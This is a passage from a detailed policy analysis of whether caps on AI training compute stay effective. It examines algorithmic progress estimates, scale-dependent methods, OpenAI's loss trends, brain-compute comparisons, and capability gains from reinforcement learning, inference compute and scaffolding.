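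If training methods did not improve, a compute cap would therefore keep working for as long as governments enforced it. By the refitted equation, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP could not get below a loss of about 1.91, whereas a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run, would reach about 1.86. Dividing the compute differently between parameters and training tokens would not help, since 20 tokens per parameter is already close to the best ratio. The capped developer therefore could not train a model with any capability that required a loss of 1.90.

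The hard part would be choosing the level of the cap. If developers had already passed that level, governments could test existing models above and below it to see roughly which capabilities the cap would remove. A cap above the current frontier would be closer to a guess, because no one would know what models trained just below it could do. The equation also describes loss averaged over general text, but a developer under a cap could spend its whole compute budget on one subject, giving up breadth to become better at, say, finding software vulnerabilities. A cap would therefore restrict general-purpose models more reliably than it would block any single skill.

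Methods have improved, however. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. With diminishing returns, steady growth in compute would have slowed the decline.

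## Whether better algorithms can replace compute

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, infers from comparisons among OpenAI's models that the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score has fallen two- to fivefold a year. A fixed legal cap on training compute can therefore become less effective as methods improve.

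Researchers call reductions in the compute needed to reach a given result algorithmic progress, although better training data accounts for some of it, perhaps most. They express it as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if a new method gets the same result as the old one with a tenth of the compute. Better methods can clearly make up for some missing compute, but how much this matters for a compute cap depends on how fast the gains arrive and whether a developer under the cap can get them.

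### Estimates of the rate

Most estimates come from records of existing models' training compute, release dates and measured capability. The simplest approach is to fix a benchmark score and find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score has fallen.

The alternative is to assume a formula. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used

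score = k × log₁₀(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by d points a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(d/k) a year. Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the answer enormously. Suppose d is 10 points. The requirement falls tenfold a year if k is 10, a hundredfold if k is 5, and only about threefold if k is 20. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, points out that Ho and colleagues had just 12 models from which to estimate k, all from Meta's Llama families.

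| Estimate | Basis | Covers | Annual fall in required compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | Pretraining only | 3× (95% interval 1.5× to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Mostly pretraining | 6× (2× to 50× across model families) |
| Scher | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Mostly pretraining, with some post-training gains | 16× or 60×, depending on the average used |
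| Epoch AI essay | The author's judgment of the evidence | All training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 3× figure leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement. Scher's figures include the effect of post-training on benchmark scores, but the compute totals behind them mostly leave out post-training compute. Scher's figures also concern "catch-up", or how quickly later developers reach a level that someone else has already reached.

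Scher's method is also sensitive to individual models. He fitted separate lines to the compute needed to reach different scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The line for a score of 45 fell about 30,000-fold a year, while the line for a score of 50 fell about twofold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach 45, using a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, but methods didn't improve that much in a week. Scher's weighted average across scores was 57×, which he rounds to 60×, and the median was 16×. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the average fell to 44× and the median did not change.

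Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute, and did better on benchmarks. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so some of its advantage comes from inference compute, which the comparison leaves out. Developers may also have tuned recent models to do well on benchmarks. After taking other evidence into account, Scher's best guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

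The statistical studies have a different weakness. One assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If developers with better methods tend to use more compute, or less, the calculation attributes some of the effect of methods to compute, or the reverse. According to the Epoch AI essay, correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. "Several times a year" seems a fair summary of the evidence, but the range of estimates is too wide to use for setting a cap's expiry date.

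### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Here *g* is again the factor by which required compute falls each year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years if *g* is 3, after two years if it is 10, and after 1.1 years if it is 60.

When better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, more organisations have enough hardware to reach it. If an H100 chip achieves half its peak speed, as the European Commission assumes, 10^26 FLOP takes about 26,000 chips running for three months, while 10^24 FLOP takes about 260. Inspectors can look for a few dozen very large data centres, but finding every cluster of 260 chips would be much harder.

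A government could try to keep up by lowering the cap. A cap that started at 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after five years if *g* was 3, and to 10^20 if *g* was 10. Nobody could enforce a cap of 10^20, because one H100 can perform that many operations in a little over two days. But a tenfold annual fall in the compute required would probably not continue for five years, especially if developers had no larger models to learn from.

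That last condition matters because developers who are catching up have advantages that those at the frontier lack. Once somebody has built a model with a given capability, others know that it is possible, may learn how it was done, and can train on the model's outputs. If governments set a worldwide cap before anyone reaches the capability they fear, developers under the cap will have no stronger model to imitate, so catch-up rates would probably overstate how fast the cap loses its effect. Catch-up rates are the right comparison when a restriction applies to one country while others continue. The same restriction can therefore remain effective for years as a worldwide limit but for much less time against a single rival.

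*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can achieve more with the compute it already has. If everyone's methods become ten times more efficient, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can match what used to take 10^25, and one with 10^26 can do what would have taken 10^27. The leader therefore gains new capabilities while weaker developers gain some that only the leader had before.

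The developers that invest most in compute tend to find new capabilities first, which gives governments some time to study a danger before it spreads. A uniform cap on training compute might shorten that time. If many developers are training at the limit, a better method could give them all the same new capability at nearly the same time. The cap would still have delayed that capability, but governments would not have had the chance to study it in one leading developer's models first.

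### Gains that appear only in large runs

The arithmetic so far applies to methods that save the same proportion of compute at any scale. Other methods save little or nothing in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so a developer limited to small runs could read about one of these and still gain little from it.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls these methods compute-independent and compute-dependent. Its main example of a compute-dependent method is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. During training, a Transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, whereas earlier designs had to process them in order. This makes good use of many chips, but comparing every token with every other adds a lot of computation, and small models may not benefit enough to make up for it.

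One estimate of the Transformer's efficiency gain uses figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier model for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The basic Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. A larger Transformer used about a fiftieth of the compute of a different system and roughly matched its performance.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models at two sizes. Together, the compute-independent methods gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and left the larger one performing about as well as the baseline. These results fit the researchers' account, but neither model was large enough for the compute-dependent methods to show a benefit. The researchers conclude that limits on hardware might slow progress but would not stop all of it.

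*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more thoroughly. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design, multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped.

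They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The Transformer's advantage did grow over the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, removing most of the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 raised the compute requirement by nearly the same proportion at every size.

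Extending these trends to 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and data accounts for another 3.7. Both changes matter more in larger runs, and together they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. All the other changes included in the estimate contribute a factor of only about 2.6. For a developer using 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods might have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better chips.

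Some of the progress in the estimates of 3× or more a year may therefore have come from one or two inventions that became more valuable as training runs grew, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. Compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period, and a cap would stop that growth. If methods had improved only by the factor of 2.6 over those 11 years, the rate would have been about 9% a year, and a hundredfold fall in required compute would have taken roughly half a century.

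But that calculation is much too favourable to a cap because it leaves out new inventions like the Transformer. A developer limited to 10^22 FLOP would have gained a factor of several hundred in effective compute as soon as it adopted the Transformer, and the cap would have lost most of its effect within a year or two. If progress comes this way, a smooth annual rate is the wrong basis for estimating how long a cap will last, because the cap may hold well for many years and then fail quickly after one discovery.

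A factor of 20 at 10^16 FLOP is also weak evidence about a developer capped at 10^24, whose runs would still be larger than the 2023 budgets in the calculation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method with a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is already about 290 at 10^23. A developer capped there instead of at 10^25 would have 100 times less compute and an efficiency gain 3.5 times smaller. Scale dependence makes the cap somewhat stronger, but the developer still keeps most of what the method offers.

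The evidence is also limited. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1-405B has over 10,000 times as many. The Epoch AI essay describes applying the results to modern compute budgets as extrapolating "heroically" across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that their two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends by 25%, but they acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Researchers also disagree about which methods are compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as compute-dependent with a gain of about 7, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2.

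Another way to estimate how much progress could continue under a compute cap is to hold compute fixed and vary the models and data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did this at 10^19 FLOP, using public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found gains of 3.7× from better models and 12.0× from better data. If the two multiply, the total is about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. These were small runs, and larger ones may have improved faster. At 1.9× a year, the compute needed for a capability would fall a hundredfold in about seven years.

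*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a reason not to discount the faster estimates too heavily. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare new methods with old ones every few months. Training runs do not grow much in that time, so growth in compute can inflate the companies' own measurements only slightly. If he is right about how they measure, a high rate of progress in those measurements would mostly reflect real inventions. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

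### How much compute research on methods needs

A cap on training might also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers have to train models to test their ideas. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines this using 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper the total compute of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

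Many of the 36 algorithmic advances took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips, and one H100 at half its peak speed could now perform as many operations in less than a day. Nine of the advances needed almost no compute, often because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers could check without training a model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model across many chips, used negligible total compute but needed a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

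Barnett then asked which innovations would have stayed within various compute caps. Limiting each project to eight H100 GPUs, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of them. Both limits are far stricter than any cap that would still allow a modern chatbot, which is why Barnett has doubts about relying on caps alone.

The catalogue probably understates how much compute the research took. It counts only the experiments in the final papers, leaving out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale. It also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, researchers with less compute would presumably have used it more carefully and might have looked for methods that suit small runs.

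Among algorithmic innovations that needed a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, with hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. According to Barnett, a cap at that level might slow research noticeably, although it would be only one-tenth to one-hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

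Others think experiments are already the main constraint. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster programming only moves the delay elsewhere, because a team still needs cluster time to test its ideas. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A method that would be excellent in a large run may also look useless in a small one, so researchers under a cap might discard it.

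Thinking of the Transformer and showing that it worked for translation took little compute, but learning that it was the right design for models trained with a million times as much compute took a series of much larger runs. A cap on compute would therefore do more to prevent researchers from confirming which ideas work at scale than from having them. The benefit of this is limited, because a developer under the cap only needs methods that work at the size of run it can legally perform, and it can test those directly.

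AI systems now help with this research, which makes the dispute more urgent. O'Shei expects them to speed up the routine work of writing scripts, setting up test runs and debugging failures, which could then take hours instead of days.

Evidence from inside the companies is hard to assess. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and, by O'Shei's account, found that the pace of overall capabilities progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, as measured by Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

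If AI systems took over the research entirely, their improvements might speed up further improvements. Economists of AI describe this with a number *r*, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last when *r* is above 1, and later when it is below 1. Existing estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and the Epoch AI essay identifies two errors in them. The estimates assume that required compute falls only threefold a year, and using the essay's tenfold figure would raise them several-fold. They also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting that would lower them. The net effect is unclear. The essay leans against runaway progress, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year.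 Even a much smaller jump would be enough to make a forbidden capability achievable under a compute cap.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's published losses have begun falling about seven times faster, the sharpest recent change in pretraining. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, and the lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

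Either a sudden improvement in methods or a sudden increase in compute could produce this pattern. The record is not enough to distinguish the two without figures for how much compute each model used.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the obvious explanation is a delayed increase in scale. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept developing better methods and its supply of chips grew. When it solved its problems with large runs, around March 2026, it could use all of these at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out of this work as two years of research bearing fruit together. The record itself is consistent with that. Mowshowitz observes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

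Some of the bend may also come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If uncorrected, this change could hide some of the progress in the earlier years, but it would not explain a steep fall in 2026, long after the change.

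Broader measures of capability have not shown a matching break. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Kaplan has since published a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time, but the two companies are hard to compare directly because the test data and tokens differ.

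If better methods caused most of the fall, developers under a cap could still have achieved much of it, and recent estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low. If larger runs caused most of it, a cap would have prevented that part.

 

If gw is right, unused methods and chips accumulated during the two years when OpenAI was not scaling up successfully, then took effect together within months. A temporary cap could produce a similar overhang. Researchers would keep improving their methods and manufacturers would keep making chips, and developers could apply both at once when the cap ended.

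### The human brain as a reference point

Nobody has established how little compute a given capability could require. The human brain is a rough comparison, since a person can learn to do most skilled work by about age 30. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of one H100, would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

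A brain that performs about 10^15 operations per second would perform about 10^24 by the age of 30. Training Llama 3.1-405B took nearly 40 times as many. A developer that could train a machine as efficiently as a person learns would need only 260 H100s for three months.

The estimate is very uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible figures ranged from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, or 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over 30 years. He also gave a probability of under 10% that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s, which would put the total above 10^30 FLOP, far beyond any training run so far. His figures are for running a system with the brain's abilities, and he acknowledged that the right software might be very hard to create.

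Evolution is the main reason to doubt the comparison. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, so 30 years of learning may be closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines estimated that evolution took around 10^41 FLOP. If developers had to repeat even a tiny fraction of that, 10^24 FLOP would be far too low an estimate.

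The small size of the genome weakens this objection. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. The weights of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Genes therefore cannot specify most of what an adult brain contains. They must provide something more like an architecture and a learning method, and the person learns the rest from experience.

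A learning method that is short to describe can still be very hard to find. But evolution's search for one corresponds to the research done before a training run, while a cap on training limits the compute used in the run itself. Once someone publishes an efficient method, other developers can use it without repeating the search. Human researchers can also reason about what to try next, which natural selection cannot do.

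The brain's compute is not a lower limit on what human-level ability requires either. The brain had to evolve from cells that together run on about 20 watts, and it had to control a body as well as think. For narrow tasks such as arithmetic, a machine needs far less compute than a brain. If Carlsmith's central estimate is roughly right, a cap of 10^24 FLOP could delay human-level ability for as long as nobody knows how to make machines learn as efficiently as the brain, but it could not rule it out permanently.

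## Capabilities gained after pretraining

A developer that cannot pretrain a larger model can still improve the one it has by training it further with reinforcement learning (RL) or letting it use more compute on each question. Much of the progress in AI since late 2024 has come from these methods, which a cap on pretraining alone does not limit.

### How RL on checkable tasks works

RL is easiest on tasks where software can check the result, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program with a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer. A checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so nobody has to write out a worked solution. The training software then changes the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. The model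 tries more problems with its new weights, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

One common method, GRPO, compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The software adjusts the model in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL of this kind therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and pretraining usually produces one.

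### How extra compute helps a finished model

A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes. If it has to answer 47 × 86 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication in one pass. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it can read those results back and only has to add them. With longer reasoning, a model can also detect a mistake and start again. RL reinforces such checks because attempts that include them succeed more often.

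A user can also run many separate attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Without a checker to pick out the right answer, a user might choose the most common one, but that fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

Tools and scaffolding can also add capabilities after pretraining. A scaffold is a program that calls the model repeatedly, runs the code it writes, returns any error messages and saves notes for later steps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) locates an agent's capability in the scaffolding as much as in the model. That seems too strong as a general claim, but a scaffold can make a large difference when it lets a model check its work partway through. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. The model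 would need about a million attempts, on average, to complete all 20 without an error. If the scaffold can test and retry each step, the model needs an average of only about 40 tries at single steps.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

The clearest sign of how much these later stages contribute comes from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who compared models' pretraining losses with their capability scores. The losses and the scores on Anthropic's index below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, and match those in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese one. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores for the same models on its public index.

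| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index at almost the same loss. Before reasoning models, the best score on the index rose by about 6 points a year, so this gap equals more than three years of progress at the old rate. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

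The comparison shows that something other than pretraining loss raised the scores, but not how much of the gain came from RL. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 more RL than GPT-4o, but both models also reason at length before answering, so training and inference compute changed together. Post-training also includes other methods, such as fine-tuning on examples of good reasoning. Two models with the same loss on OpenAI's code may also have learned different things from other text. Benchmarks consist mostly of questions with checkable answers, which this kind of RL trains models to answer, so the index may overstate the gain in messier work.

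Models built on the same pretrained base give a somewhat cleaner comparison. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used one base for V3 and its reasoning model R1, which scored 133.1 and 139.7 on Epoch AI's index. An updated V3 from March 2025, with the same base and better post-training, scored 137.1 without reasoning at length before answering. This suggests that post-training without long reasoning could produce more than half of R1's advantage over the original V3, though the uncertainty on each score is several points wide.

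The timing of progress also suggests that RL contributed to it. In a comment from late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes by a pseudonymous AI writer, observes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. The comment suggests that this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research, and the dates alone cannot show which explanation is right. Mowshowitz similarly attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

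### Whether RL creates abilities or brings them out

If RL only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, a cap on pretraining still limits what the model can become. Pachocki's view that most techniques harness an intelligence built in pretraining would fit this account of RL. The best-known experiment supporting the account is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

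"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning (RL), giving both up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. Most of the maths models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their RL used practice problems from GSM8K and MATH. The RL versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts on the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9%. One RL model began nearly 30% ahead of its base on a hard competition test but still fell behind with more attempts.

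Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2%. RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL model could solve only A.

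The base models could have solved some problems by lucky guessing, since maths problems were graded only on the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one attempt contained correct reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the solutions the RL models wrote. They concluded that the RL methods they tested made good solutions more frequent but added no new kinds of reasoning.

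*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes this ("RLVR" is RL with verifiable rewards, the method described above). Throughout RL, the researchers retested the problems that a base model had failed on all 256 attempts. A "non-trivial fraction" became solvable, including some on a benchmark outside the training data. Meanwhile, the model stopped solving some other problems, and those losses increasingly hid the gains in the total. When the researchers trained only on problems that the base model had failed on all eight attempts, the total rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

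This is good evidence that a falling total can hide new successes, but weaker evidence that the base model could never have solved those problems. A model that succeeds on one attempt in a thousand still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. RL may have made rare successes common on some of the newly solvable problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on borderline problems, which the base model solves only occasionally. With a limited number of attempts, the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it has produced a right one. This suggests that the losses come from a flaw in current methods that developers could fix. Models also get no training signal from problems they always fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this and argues that a suitable sequence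 of training problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

Studies of the models' internals have not settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can link to particular behaviour. Most of the reasoning features already existed in the base model and grew stronger, but 13 became associated with reasoning only during RL. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed models' outputs without changing how they represent arithmetic errors internally. These findings are compatible, since RL could build a few new features and leave most of the model's internals unchanged.

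The distinction matters less to a regulator than the dispute suggests. If RL raises a model's success rate on each step of a 20-step task from 50% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from about one in a million to 36%. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but on any realistic budget the model can now do a task it couldn't do before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports something similar for long software tasks, some of which models could not do before RL with any amount of inference compute.

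The experiments by Yue and colleagues also used small models and modest amounts of RL. One of their coding models trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. Even if they are right about the ceiling, the RL models' single-attempt scores remained well short of what the base models could reach in 256 attempts, so better RL could extract much more from existing models.

### What still depends on pretraining

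Some abilities do seem to follow pretraining closely. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. Epoch AI notes that reasoning within a single pass has been improving exponentially, apparently not because of RL.

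Longer reasoning does not lower a model's pretraining loss, a point overfeed.news attributes to OpenAI in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A capped model might therefore need pages of working to reach the same answer as a larger one. The delay would matter in a fast-moving contest, such as attacking and defending a computer network, but much less in a research project that can run overnight.

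RL is also a slow way to teach facts. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct answer for every token the model predicts. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information, so the results of a million attempts would fit in 125 kilobytes. Programs that learned Go from wins and losses showed that this can be enough to build a skill through practice, but it is a very poor substitute for learning facts from a large body of text.

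Anthropic's recent models also suggest that pretraining still counts. Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and scored 169.9 on the company's index. Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and scored 179.4, and an unreleased model from November 2026 had 0.225 and scored 186.3. Lower loss went with higher capability, though post-training was presumably improving too. There are exceptions even in this short period. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score. (Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal settings, and Epoch AI's public index gives Fable 5 only 162.5, so scores from the two indexes should not be mixed for these models.)

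### How much compute RL uses

According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning (RL) was still a small part of total training cost when OpenAI made o1 and o3. It has grown a great deal since. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that RL for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's industry blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Few developers publish such figures, so it is unclear how typical this is.

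A rough calculation shows how RL can reach that scale. Take the model from the earlier scaling table with 91 billion parameters and 10^24 FLOP of pretraining. Suppose that each step of RL uses 1,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Over 5,000 steps, the model writes 800 billion tokens. Writing a token costs about 2N operations and training on it costs another 6N, so the total is

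8 × (9.1 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^11) ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

or more than half the cost of pretraining.

Runs of this length are realistic. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give steady "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. Ten times as much RL in the example would use nearly six times as much compute as pretraining, so compute limits would soon constrain RL too if regulators count it.

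RL also takes more chip time per operation than pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because so much of RL consists of generating text. If the rates are 25% and 10%, a developer that spends equal chip time on both stages performs 40% as many operations in RL as in pretraining. A limit on chips would therefore restrict RL more tightly than a limit on operations would.

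### The exchange rate between training and inference

No one has reliably measured how much inference compute can substitute for a given amount of pretraining compute. Ansari writes that a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. He gives no experimental evidence for these numbers.

Toby Ord compared two charts OpenAI published of o1's scores on AIME, an American maths competition. About 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that matching the inference gain would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

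Epoch AI doubts that figure. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes, and a newer RL method has shown more than twice the slope of GRPO in smaller experiments. Doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000 to 100. The ratios also compare very different amounts of compute. Multiplying the inference compute for a single question by 100 may cost a user a few dollars, while multiplying the compute for a large RL run by 100 would be extremely expensive.

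Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they start training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts both training compute (6ND, for N parameters and D tokens) and the compute used to sample many answers, and finds that the best choice is then a smaller model trained on much more text. Under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 30 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens instead of one with 91 billion on 1.8 trillion. By the refitted scaling law, the loss would be only slightly worse, at 1.972 instead of 1.960. Generating each token would take a third as much compute, so the developer could make three times as many attempts with the same inference compute.

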